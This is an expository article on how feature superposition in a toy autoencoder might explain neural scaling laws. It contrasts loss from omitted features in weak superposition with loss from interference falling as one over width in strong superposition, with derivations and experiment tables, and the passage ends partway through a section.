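# Superposition as an explanation of neural scaling laws

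## Scaling laws, features and the toy model

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's error to resources such as the number of trained weights or the amount of training data. The usual measure of a language model's error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. As models grow, this loss falls smoothly and follows a power law over a wide range of model sizes.

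Researchers plan expensive training runs with these formulas, but nobody has settled why they hold. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes a geometric reason. A language model represents far more features of text than its hidden state has dimensions, so the vectors for these features overlap. The overlap causes errors, which shrink as the hidden state gets wider.

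### The scaling law

The most common form of the law is

L = A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D + L₀

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (trained weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants A and B and the two exponents to measured losses. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains for a model of any size because text is not fully predictable. The reducible loss is L − L₀.

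The size exponent α_N determines how much a larger model reduces the loss. If data are so plentiful that only the first term matters, doubling N halves the reducible loss when the exponent is 1. When the exponent is 0.34, doubling N reduces it by about a fifth (2^−0.34 ≈ 0.79), and halving it takes a model almost eight times as large.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the first broad measurements on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The size exponent was 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and the data exponent was 0.095. The formula had no irreducible term, so these exponents describe the total loss. A total that includes a constant floor falls proportionally more slowly than the part above the floor, so 0.076 is not directly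 comparable with 0.34.

The 0.34 comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced the three-term form above. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted α_N = 0.34, a data exponent of 0.28 and an irreducible loss of 1.69. They concluded that parameters and tokens should increase in equal proportion as the compute budget grows. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The three-term formula is now named after Chinchilla.

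*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted them. The new fit gave a size exponent of 0.348 and a data exponent of 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, and an irreducible loss of 1.82. The size exponent, which matters most here, changed little, even though the original optimizer had stopped too early and rounding had made the published fit worse still.

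With the refitted constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and training has a predicted loss of about 1.97. The irreducible part is 1.82 of that, and the size and data terms add roughly 0.08 each. So for large models, a theory of how loss falls with model size explains a few per cent of the total loss.

The fitted size exponent depends on which parameters are counted. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced the disagreement between the two studies mainly to the embedding parameters, the table that gives each token its input vector. Kaplan and colleagues had left these out and had also studied smaller models, where the table is a large share of the total. It accounts for about 16 million of the 42 million parameters in the smallest Chinchilla model, but only about one per cent of those in the largest. According to Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025),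 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, including the embeddings raised Pearce and Song's fitted exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar change on the Chinchilla data, from 0.199 to 0.481, when they subtracted or added up to 40 million parameters in every model's count.

Curve fitting adds more doubt. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for all the curves that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. A theory that predicts an exponent close to 0.35 therefore gets less support from the match than an error bar of 0.02 suggests.

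### From size to width

A transformer's parameter count, N, depends on both its width and its depth. The width, m, is the number of dimensions of the hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer. The depth, ℓ, is the number of layers. In a standard transformer, N is roughly 12m²ℓ, excluding the embeddings. Because N grows faster than m, an exponent for width is larger than the corresponding exponent for parameter count.

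Liu and colleagues concentrate on width because the hidden state is a bottleneck. A vocabulary of more than fifty thousand tokens, and any more abstract concepts the model uses, must fit into a few thousand dimensions at most. However, Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that, at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed by only a few per cent over a wide range of shapes. The loss of a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 was within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. If width alone mattered, the wider model should have been clearly better, so depth must also contribute, and the account has to include it.

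### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treat each feature as a direction in the hidden space. Feature i has a vector W_i, and the hidden state is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. They admit that it is hard to define a feature satisfactorily in general, but toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter chooses the features in advance.

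To read feature i back out of the hidden state h, the simplest method is to take the inner product of h with W_i. If all the vectors have length 1, the result is

W_i · h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j

where x_i is the strength of feature i. The inner product W_i · W_j is the overlap of two features. It is 0 when their vectors are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sum on the right is interference, the error that other active features add to the readout of this one.

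Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. For example, a hidden space of three dimensions holds at most three mutually perpendicular vectors. A network with six features to represent can give those vectors to three features, recovering them perfectly and discarding the other three, or it can represent all six with vectors that partly overlap.

The six vectors can be placed in several ways. They can form three opposite pairs, one along each axis, so that each vector has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with the other four. They can also lie along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, so that every overlap has size 1/√5, or about 0.45. In both arrangements, each vector's squared overlaps with the other five add up to 1.

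For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of distinct vectors is at least n(n−m)/m. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this classical bound. With n = 6 and m = 3, the bound is 6, or 1 per feature. Rearranging the vectors can spread the overlap differently or change its signs, but it cannot bring the total below the bound.

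### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer dimensions and is trained to reproduce it. Most of their experiments gave all features the same frequency and weighted the loss so that some mattered more than others. Liu and colleagues reused this design but changed the data so that features differ in how often they occur.

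An input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature:

x_i = u_i v_i

The switch u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli variable). The strength v_i is uniform between 0 and 2, so an active feature has an average strength of 1. All the draws are independent. The network has a matrix W with n rows and m columns, where m is much smaller than n, and a bias b_i for each feature. It computes

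h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training lowers the squared error, the sum of (y_i − x_i)² over all features, averaged over inputs. Row W_i of the matrix is the feature vector of feature i, and the network uses it both to write the feature into the hidden state and to read it out. When W_i is zero, the network does not represent feature i.

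Features are numbered from the most frequent to the least. In the main experiments, p_i is proportional to 1/i^α, where the data exponent α sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. At α = 0 all features are equally common. At α = 1 the tenth feature is a tenth as common as the first, which is close to how word frequencies fall in natural language. The activation density E is the sum of all the p_i, which is the expected number of active features in one input. Liu and colleagues set E to 1. With n = 1,000 and α = 1, the most common feature then appears in about 13% of inputs and the rarest in about one input in 7,500. In a separate test at α = 1, they varied E and found that the loss was roughly proportional to E and that the exponent for width did not change.

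Most of their runs used 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. A set of larger runs used 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They also added a term to the training rule that either shrinks the feature vectors or pushes them towards length 1. This let them control how much superposition a model ended up with and compare weak and strong superposition on the same data.

The toy model has no transformer layers and copies its input, whereas a language model predicts a token it has not seen. It also uses squared error, while language models use cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues accept these simplifications to isolate the loss that comes from representation. Testing whether the result carries over requires measurements on real models. Elhage and colleagues likewise said it was very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones.

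### Why superposition needs sparsity and a nonlinearity

Without the ReLU, the toy model gains nothing from superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear version with 20 features and 5 dimensions, and it always represented the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the data were. The version with a ReLU did the same when features were always active. As features became active less often, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated arrangements.

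For example, consider a model that represents 1,000 features as random vectors of length 1 in 100 dimensions. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, which is 0.01 here. If a single feature is active with strength 1, it causes errors in a linear readout of the 999 others, and the squared errors add up to 999 × 0.01, or about 10. Leaving that feature out would give a squared error of only 1, the square of its strength. Choosing the vectors carefully hardly helps, because the lower bound on squared overlaps still leaves a squared error of 9 per feature.

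A linear network can reduce interference only by shortening all the vectors, which also weakens the true signal. At the best length, the error for a well-spread set of vectors is 0.9. Keeping 100 features perfectly and dropping 900 gives the same average error if all features are equally common. Shi and colleagues show more generally that, for independent features of equal variance, even a linear readout with separate vectors for writing and reading cannot bring the total error below that of losing n − m features. When some features are more common than others, a linear network does best to keep the common ones.

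The ReLU reduces the interference because most of the outputs should be zero. About half of the random overlaps are negative, and the ReLU sets the negative outputs they cause to zero, which cuts the interference from 10 to about 5. A negative bias removes most of the rest. The overlaps in this example have a typical size of 0.1, so a bias of −0.2 leaves only about 23 of the 999 outputs that should be zero above zero, and the ReLU removes the others. The remaining interference is about 0.06. The bias also lowers the output for the active feature from 1 to 0.8, which adds another 0.04 to the error.

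| How the network stores 1,000 equally common features in 100 dimensions | Squared error when one feature of strength 1 is active |
|---|---|
| Keeps 100 cleanly, leaves out 900 | 0 or 1; average 0.90 |
| Random unit vectors, linear readout | about 10 |
| Random vectors of the best length, linear readout | about 0.91 |
| Random unit vectors, ReLU | about 5 |
| Random unit vectors, ReLU and a bias of −0.2 | about 0.10 |

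With a ReLU and a suitable bias, storing every feature is about nine times better than dropping 900 of them. Training can improve on this because it adjusts the vectors and biases together.

The advantage depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active in any one input. Interference accumulates as more features become active. If 25 features are active at strength 1, the typical false reading grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and a bias large enough to suppress it would also remove much of the signal. The active features also interfere with one another, which the ReLU cannot correct.

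Shi and colleagues work out a still smaller case exactly, with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. One gets the vector +1 and the other −1, so the hidden state is their difference. A ReLU on each side recovers both features correctly unless they occur together, when the hidden state is zero and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and treating the other as always absent. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. The best linear readout of the same shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

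### The question about width

None of this yet says how the loss changes with m. In the toy model the input is fully recoverable once there are as many dimensions as features, so there is no irreducible loss to subtract. Liu and colleagues hold n fixed, train models of increasing width and fit the final loss as

L ∝ 1/m^α_m

where α_m is the width exponent. A power law is not guaranteed. The loss might fall along some other curve, or its exponent might depend on the frequencies of the features, on the way the network packs them, or on both. It matters in particular whether the network drops the rare features (weak superposition) or keeps nearly all of them with overlapping vectors (strong superposition). For each case, the account has to answer the same question: when is the loss a power law in width, and with what exponent?

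## Weak superposition: loss from the features left out

In weak superposition, almost all of the loss comes from the features the network leaves out, and how fast the loss falls as the network gets wider depends on how common those features are.

### Measuring how much a network represents

In the trained toy models, the rows of W tend to have lengths close to 0 or close to 1, with few in between. Liu and colleagues therefore count a feature as represented if its row is longer than 1/2. The represented fraction is

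φ_1/2 = (number of features with ‖W_i‖ > 1/2) / n

where ‖W_i‖ is the length of row i. The exact threshold matters little while the two groups are well separated. Because W_i both writes and reads the feature, a row of length s returns s² times the feature's strength (before any bias). A row of length 0.95 returns 90% of the strength, and a row of length 1/2 returns only a quarter.

In weak superposition, φ_1/2 is about m/n, so the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions. In strong superposition, φ_1/2 is about 1. With 1,000 features and a width of 100, the two values are about 0.1 and 1.

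### Setting the regime separately from the data

In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, how much superposition a network learned depended on the data. Sparsity and similar importance among features both favour superposition. This makes the width exponent harder to study, because making the feature frequencies fall more steeply changes how common the missing features are and can also change how many are missing. If the exponent then changes, either could be the cause.

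Liu and colleagues separated the two with weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights a little at every step. Besides the usual step that reduces the error, their optimizer changes each row by the rule

W_i ← W_i − ηγW_i, if γ ≥ 0

W_i ← W_i − ηγW_i(1/‖W_i‖ − 1), if γ < 0

where η is the learning rate and γ sets the strength and direction of the effect. A positive γ shrinks every row in proportion to its length. A row survives only if the error-reducing steps keep lengthening it, and rare features get less of this support because they appear in few training examples. A negative γ lengthens rows shorter than 1 and shortens rows longer than 1, so it pulls rare and common features alike towards unit length.

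This control worked across all the widths and frequency distributions they tested. An experimenter can therefore keep the frequencies fixed, change only γ, and see whether the loss curve changes. A causal claim about superposition needs this kind of intervention. Shi and colleagues make the related point that, in language models, a match between a predicted and a measured exponent does not identify the mechanism behind it.

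However, weight decay also changes the lengths of the remaining rows, and when it is too strong, it removes features that the network could have stored without interference.

### Adding up the missing features

Suppose that a network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others. The represented features add nothing to the loss. For a missing feature the output is 0, so the squared error is x_i². This is v_i² when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The average of v_i² is 4/3, and the feature is active with probability p_i. Adding the expected errors gives

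L ≈ (4/3) Σ_{i>m} p_i

The sum is the expected number of ignored features that are active in an input. With an activation density of 1, a network that ignores every feature has a loss of 4/3.

The network could do slightly better by outputting a small constant for each missing feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that the best constant is p_i, which reduces the feature's contribution to the loss from (4/3)p_i to (4/3)p_i − p_i². The reduction is tiny for rare features. With 1,000 features, α = 1 and a width of 10, it is below 1% for every missing feature. In practice, the biases of missing features usually settle at negative values, where the ReLU outputs zero and training has no gradient to raise them.

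To see how the loss depends on width, let p_i = C/i^α and replace the sum by an integral. For any α other than 1,

Σ_{i>m} p_i ≈ ∫_m^n C i^(−α) di = C (m^(1−α) − n^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

If α is greater than 1 and n is far larger than m, the term with n is negligible. The loss is then proportional to 1/m^(α−1), so the width exponent is

α_m = α − 1

For example, α = 1.5 gives a width exponent of 0.5, so quadrupling the width halves the loss. Doubling the width halves the loss only if α = 2, which makes the tenth feature a hundred times rarer than the first.

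When α = 1, the integral is instead C ln(n/m). For n = 50,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces the logarithm from ln 50 ≈ 3.91 to ln 25 ≈ 3.22, which removes only about 18% of the loss. Each further doubling subtracts the same amount, about 0.69C. The loss therefore falls linearly with the logarithm of the width, rather than as a power law.

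When α is below 1, the many rare features together account for most of the activations, so the loss hardly falls until the width is a sizeable fraction of the number of features. The table shows the tail sum for a network with 1,000 features.

| Data exponent α | Loss is roughly proportional to | Fall in loss from m = 10 to m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n − m | 9% |
| 0.5 | √n − √m | 24% |
| 1 | ln(n/m) | 50% |
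| 1.5 | 1/√m − 1/√n | 75% |
| 2 | 1/m − 1/n | 90% |

At α = 1.5, a pure power law with exponent 0.5 would give a fall of 68% instead of 75%. The difference comes from the term with n, which makes the curve steeper than a power law with exponent α − 1 and bends it downwards. This term is (m/n)^(α−1) times the size of the main term. At α = 1.5, that ratio drops below 10% only when there are more than 100 features per dimension, and the threshold is far higher when α is closer to 1.

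### Experiments with 1,000 features

In the smaller runs, Liu and colleagues trained 1,020 networks, one for each combination of six widths from 10 to 100, 17 values of α from 0 to 2, and ten values of γ from −1 to 1. Each network trained for 20,000 steps on newly generated data, so it could not memorize a fixed training set.

When γ was positive, the measured losses agreed closely with the tail sum. The sum started after the first φ_1/2·n features, where φ_1/2 is the fraction of features represented, as measured in each trained network, rather than after the first m. The measured losses were slightly higher than the sum because the features represented were not exactly the most frequent ones. When γ was negative, the tail sum was close to zero but the loss was not, so the loss in that regime must come from something other than missing features, which the next section explains is interference.

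This agreement supports the step from missing features to loss. The formula α_m = α − 1 also requires the number of represented features to grow in proportion to the width, which did not always happen. When α was above 1 and γ was close to 1, the decay was so strong that some networks represented fewer than m features, and the number sometimes stopped growing with width. The loss then no longer followed a power law.

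To test the formula, they looked for the networks closest to the ideal case, in which the matrix WWᵀ has ones in the first m places on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For each of the 170 combinations of α and γ, they measured the largest departure from this pattern over the six widths, and they kept the nine combinations with the smallest departures. These nine had α above 1, and their fitted width exponents were close to α − 1. Networks with γ near 0.5 came closest to the ideal.

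They selected these cases by their weights, not their losses, so the selection did not guarantee a match with the formula. Still, the test confirms the formula only in a small part of the range they scanned. The match also cannot be exact, because 1,000 features are too few for the term with n to vanish. At α = 1.5, the tail sum itself gives an average exponent of about 0.6 over these widths.

For α below 1, the fitted exponents were small. A straight line on logarithmic axes still fitted many of the loss curves fairly well, but only because the loss changed so little, which makes the good fit weak evidence for a power law.

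### Three frequency distributions

In the larger runs, with 10,240 features and eight widths, Liu and colleagues set γ to 0.1 for weak superposition and compared three ways in which frequency could fall with rank:

- a power law, with p_i proportional to 1/i^1.2
- an exponential, with p_i proportional to e^(−i/400)
- a straight line, with p_i proportional to n − i

In all three cases, φ_1/2 stayed close to m/n and the tail sum predicted the losses well. Only the power-law frequencies gave a loss close to a power law.

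The tail sums show why the other two fail. For exponential frequencies, the loss is proportional to e^(−m/400), so doubling the width from 8 to 16 removes 2% of the loss, while doubling it from 512 to 1,024 removes 72%. For linear frequencies, the loss is proportional to (1 − m/n)², and increasing the width from 8 to 1,024 removes only 19%.

For the power-law result, Liu and colleagues fitted only the five largest widths, from 64 to 1,024, whereas they fitted all eight for the other two curves. Because α = 1.2 is close to 1, the term with n is still large. Over those five widths, the tail sum has an average exponent of about 0.4, twice α − 1, and it gets steeper as the width grows. The experiment therefore shows a loss curve that is nearly straight on logarithmic axes over a sixteenfold range of widths, but it does not confirm the exponent α − 1. The nine selected cases are better evidence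 for that exponent.

In weak superposition, the loss follows a power law in width if the feature frequencies follow a sufficiently steep power law, and the data determine the loss exponent. Data with α = 1.3 would give a width exponent of 0.3, and α = 1.6 would give 0.6. The same tail sum appears in the theory that networks learn discrete skills in order of frequency, which a later section covers.

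### What the derivation assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the network learns features strictly in order of frequency. If a network represented m features chosen at random, the expected loss would be proportional to 1 − m/n for any frequency distribution, and there would be no power law. The trained networks follow frequency order approximately. Frequency is the right ranking here because the loss gives all features equal weight. If some features mattered more than others, the best ranking would be frequency multiplied by importance.

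The derivation also gives each represented feature exactly one dimension, but Shi and colleagues describe evidence that some concepts in language models span several. If every feature took up k dimensions, the network would represent m/k features, and the loss would be k^(α−1) times higher at every width, with the same exponent. For α = 1.5, where the exponent is 0.5, k = 2 would make the loss about 1.4 times higher. The exponent changes only if the number of dimensions per feature depends on the width. If the number of represented features grows as m^s, the width exponent becomes s(α − 1).

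Dividing features sharply into represented and ignored is also a simplification. Shi and colleagues review a related toy model in which the most important features get their own dimensions, features of intermediate importance share dimensions, and the least important are dropped.

### Why weak superposition has to be imposed

For sparse, independent features, storing exactly m of them cleanly is never the best solution. Guo and colleagues prove this by adding one more feature, m + 1, with a vector opposite to that of feature m. Representing the new feature lowers the expected loss by (4/3)p_{m+1} − p_{m+1}². An opposite pair causes errors only when both features are active, and here those errors raise the expected loss by (4/3)p_m p_{m+1}. For 1,000 features, α = 1 and a width of 100, the reduction is about 750 times the increase.

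Guo and colleagues also trained the toy model without weight decay. One set of runs used 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active in an average input. Narrow networks left many features out, but they always represented more features than they had dimensions. Networks with a width of about 350 or more represented every feature. When the frequencies differed moderately, the networks represented the more frequent features first, as the derivation assumes. Loss from missing features can therefore arise without weight decay, but the features that are represented still share dimensions.

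Without weight decay, Guo and colleagues found a clear division between represented and ignored features only for α up to about 1. At α = 2, where frequencies fall more steeply, row lengths varied continuously from common to rare features, so a threshold at 1/2 no longer separated two groups. Liu and colleagues did see two groups over the whole range up to α = 2, but they trained their networks with weight decay, at a γ of about 0.55. The formula α_m = α − 1 relies on a clean division and applies only when α is greater than 1. In this toy model, that division therefore depends on weight decay for much of the range in which the formula gives a power law.

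## Strong superposition: why interference falls as one over width

In strong superposition, almost all of the loss comes from interference between overlapping feature vectors. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies, whether or not some features are far more common than others. The width exponent would then be 1, so doubling the width would halve the loss.

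The argument starts from the fact that random vectors in m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, no arrangement has a much lower average. Squared error then converts these squared overlaps into loss. The geometric claims have short proofs, but the conversion into loss needs more care because the ReLU and the biases remove most of the interference before it reaches the output.

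### The overlap of random vectors

Take two vectors of length 1, w and u, that point in independent random directions in m dimensions. Rotating the whole space leaves their overlap unchanged, so w can lie along the first axis, and the overlap is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squares of the m coordinates of u add up to 1 and all have the same average, so

⟨(w · u)²⟩ = ⟨u₁²⟩ = 1/m

where the angle brackets denote an average.

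The average of u₁⁴ is 3/(m(m+2)), so the variance of the squared overlap is

3/(m(m+2)) − 1/m² = 2(m−1)/(m²(m+2)) ≈ 2/m²

The standard deviation of the squared overlaps, about 1.4/m, is larger than their mean, so they vary a lot from pair to pair. Among 1,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions, where a typical overlap is 0.1, the largest is usually about 0.45. Training can even out these differences, which lowers the variance, but it can reduce the average much less.

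### The best possible arrangement

The lower bound on total squared overlap, n(n−m)/m, applies to any n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. To prove it, let the vectors be the rows of W, so that the entries of the n × n matrix WWᵀ are their inner products. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is therefore at least n²/m, which it reaches when m of them equal n/m. This sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes n, so the overlaps between distinct vectors contribute at least n²/m − n = n(n−m)/m.

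Dividing by the n(n−1) ordered pairs gives a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, (n−m)/(m(n−1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of this mean, so

max |W_i · W_j| ≥ κ = √((n−m)/(m(n−1)))

This is the Welch bound. When n is much larger than m, κ is close to 1/√m. For 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, κ² is 0.0090, while random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 0.0100 on average. The best arrangement therefore reduces the mean squared overlap by only 10%, or by 1% with 10,000 vectors.

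A set of vectors reaches the Welch bound only if every overlap has the same size, κ. Mathematicians call such a set an equiangular tight frame. The six lines through the corners of an icosahedron form one, with κ = 1/√5. Three vectors at 120° to one another in a plane form another, with κ = 1/2. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses these three vectors to represent red, green and blue. Every colour that mixes at most two of the three then has its own point in the plane. When all three can be active together, different colours can share a point, as a dark red and a medium salmon do. Recovery therefore depends on sparsity even when the vectors are as far apart as possible.

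An equiangular tight frame in m dimensions has at most m(m+1)/2 vectors, because the matrices W_iᵀW_i formed from its vectors W_i are linearly independent and the space of symmetric m × m matrices has only m(m+1)/2 dimensions. The two examples reach this limit, with six vectors in three dimensions and three in two. In 100 dimensions the limit is 5,050. For many combinations of n and m below the limit, no such frame exists.

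Overlaps can still be small when the number of vectors exceeds the limit. Random vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, however many there are. Shi and colleagues note that, for any fixed tolerance, the number of vectors whose overlaps all stay within it can grow exponentially with m. The limit of about m²/2 applies only to sets whose overlaps all have exactly the same size. This restriction matters because Liu and colleagues use m²/2 to explain what happens when frequencies are very skewed.

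### From overlaps to loss

With a linear readout, one active feature of strength v causes a total squared error of about v²n/m, which is proportional to 1/m. But strong superposition is beneficial only because the ReLU and the biases remove nearly all of this error. The explanation therefore holds only if the small remainder is also proportional to 1/m.

The Welch bound limits overlaps before the ReLU acts on them, so it does not answer this question. Negative overlaps do no harm when only one feature is active. In the 120° example, every overlap is −1/2, and Shi and colleagues point out that the ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly, despite the large squared overlaps.

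This works only for small numbers of features, because at most 2m nonzero vectors in m dimensions can have overlaps that are all zero or negative. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that in an equiangular tight frame with more than m + 1 vectors, every vector except at most one has a fairly even mix of positive and negative overlaps. With many more features than dimensions, positive interference is unavoidable, and the biases must offset it.

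Liu and colleagues write down the exact loss for inputs with one active feature, but they could not find the W and b that minimize it. They argue that good biases should be slightly negative and of the same order as the overlaps, 1/√m. The effect of such biases is easy to calculate if the rows are random vectors of length 1. Write each overlap as g/√m, where g is approximately a standard normal variable, and give every feature the bias −c/√m. When one feature is active with strength 1, the squared error is

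(1/m) × [c² + (n−1) ⟨ReLU(g − c)²⟩]

The term c² comes from the active feature, whose output the bias lowers from 1 to 1 − c/√m. The other term is the interference that the bias does not remove. The width appears only in the factor 1/m, so the best value of c is the same at every width, and the whole error is proportional to 1/m. For 1,000 features, the best c is about 2.4.

| Width | Best bias | Error from the lowered signal | Error from remaining interference | Total |
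|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.34 | 0.118 | 0.030 | 0.148 |
| 100 | −0.24 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.074 |
| 200 | −0.17 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

About four fifths of the loss comes from the bias. A wider network has smaller overlaps, so it can use a smaller bias, which damages the signal less. If the bias stayed the same as the width grew, the error would stop falling. The number of features has only a weak effect. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the bracket from about 7.4 to about 11.

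This calculation derives the exponent for one arrangement, which is not the best one. A trained network can also make its rows longer than 1, which strengthens the signal and offsets the bias. If every active feature had a strength of 1 and appeared alone, longer rows could cancel the bias completely. But strengths in the toy model range from 0 to 2, so no single length corrects all of them.

Guo and colleagues include this adjustment in an approximate solution of the toy model with equally common features. They give all the represented features the same length and the same bias, treat the interference as normally distributed, and set its variance to the minimum that the bound on squared overlaps allows. They then choose the length, the bias and the number of represented features that minimize the loss. When the network represents everything, and the active features are numerous but still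 far fewer than the dimensions, the total loss is

L ≈ (2/3) (E²/m) ln(n/E)

where E is the activation density, the average number of active features.

The formula follows in a few steps:

- With E features active, the interference in one readout has a variance of about (4/3)E/m.
- To keep false readings rare among n features, the squared bias must be about 2 ln(n/E) times this variance.
- The best row length reduces the damage to each active feature to a quarter of the squared bias.
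- Multiplying by the E active features gives the total.

Interference among the active features adds another term of order E²/m, without the logarithm. This term is also proportional to 1/m, so it does not change the exponent.

The networks that Guo and colleagues trained had a loss close to this theory's prediction, though slightly below it. This is the closest thing to an analytic confirmation of the exponent. Guo and colleagues also trained without the modified weight decay that Liu and colleagues used, which shows that the exponent does not depend on it.

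Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a related result about features that are simply on or off. If the vectors are well spread and the active features are a random set of up to about m/ln n, a ReLU with a small negative bias identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability. Equiangular tight frames guarantee this for every possible set only up to a number of active features of order √m. The limits differ because the interference from k features can all add up to k/√m in the worst case, while in a random set positive and negative contributions largely cancel, leaving a typical total of √(k/m). The theorem proves that overlaps of order 1/√m and a small bias are enough to separate active features from inactive ones. It does not give a loss exponent, because it does not address how accurately the network recovers the features' strengths.

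### Exponents in trained networks

To test the prediction, Liu and colleagues repeated their large weak-superposition runs with γ set to −1, so that the networks represented all the features.

| How frequency falls with rank | Fitted width exponent | Widths in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially, as e^(−i/400) | 1.01 ± 0.05 | 8 to 1,024 |
| As a power law, 1/i^1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.1 | 32 to 1,024 |
| Linearly, as n − i | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 32 to 1,024 |

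The paper's October 2025 revision reports the same three values as the first version, from May 2025. For the power-law and linear frequencies, Liu and colleagues left the two narrowest widths out of the fits because they fitted only the straight part of each curve.

In strong superposition, all three loss curves are close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, unlike in weak superposition, and the losses are lower. The data are the same, so the difference must come from how the networks represent the features.

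The fitted exponent for linear frequencies is about two error bars below 1. The finite number of features does not explain this, because the bound on squared overlaps contains the factor n − m, which shrinks as the network widens and should make the fitted exponent slightly larger than 1. The experiment supports an exponent near 1 for all three distributions, but not exactly 1 for each.

The smaller runs covered more frequency distributions. In strong superposition, the exponent stayed near 1 as α rose from 0 to about 1.5. The later paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes the 1/m law as robust to a range of details in the data. That is fair for the toy model as long as frequencies do not fall too steeply and the network is wide enough.

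### How wide the network must be

The 1/m law starts only above a certain width. Leaving a feature out costs the same at every width, while representing it costs more in a narrow network, where interference is stronger. Guo and colleagues find that the two costs become comparable at a critical width

m* ~ E ln(n/E)

up to a constant factor. Below m*, the network leaves features out and the loss falls slowly as the width grows. Above it, the network represents everything and the loss falls approximately as 1/m.

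For their runs with 10,000 features and E = 50, E ln(n/E) is about 265. Full representation began at a width of about 350, so the constant is close to 1. The expression also resembles the condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, whose limit of m/ln n active features requires m to be at least of order E ln n. Full representation therefore stops being worthwhile at roughly the width where a simple threshold stops separating active from inactive features.

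For the small runs of Liu and colleagues, with n = 1,000 and E = 1, the expression gives a width of about 7. This is only a rough estimate, because the theory assumes many active features. But it is below the narrowest width they trained, which helps explain why they saw the 1/m law over the whole range.

In Guo and colleagues' formula, the loss grows approximately as E², rather than in proportion to E as in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The experiments cover different ranges. Liu and colleagues used α = 1 and could raise E only from 1 to about 7.5, because at that point the most common feature is active in every input. When features are active one at a time, each activation causes its own errors, so doubling the number of activations doubles the loss. When many features are active together, doubling E also doubles the interference with each active feature, so the loss roughly quadruples.

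The runs of Liu and colleagues probably lie between these cases. They plotted the effect at a width of 63, not far above the critical width, which is roughly 37 at E = 7.5. In both results, E changes the coefficient of the 1/m law but not its exponent. However, a larger E also raises the critical width, so the law can stop holding for a network of fixed width.

### Strongly and weakly represented features

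In Liu and colleagues' strong-superposition networks, the row lengths form two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below, with very few rows in between. The longer rows belong to the more frequent features. Liu and colleagues call features with rows longer than 1 "strongly represented" and the others "weakly represented". Both kinds count as represented under the earlier threshold of 1/2.

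The number of strongly represented features was much larger than the width m and roughly followed m²/2 until it reached the total number of features. With 1,000 features, m²/2 is 50 at a width of 10, about 310 at 25, and above 1,000 from 45 onward. The mean squared overlap among the strongly represented features was close to κ², and the weakly represented features had larger overlaps on average.

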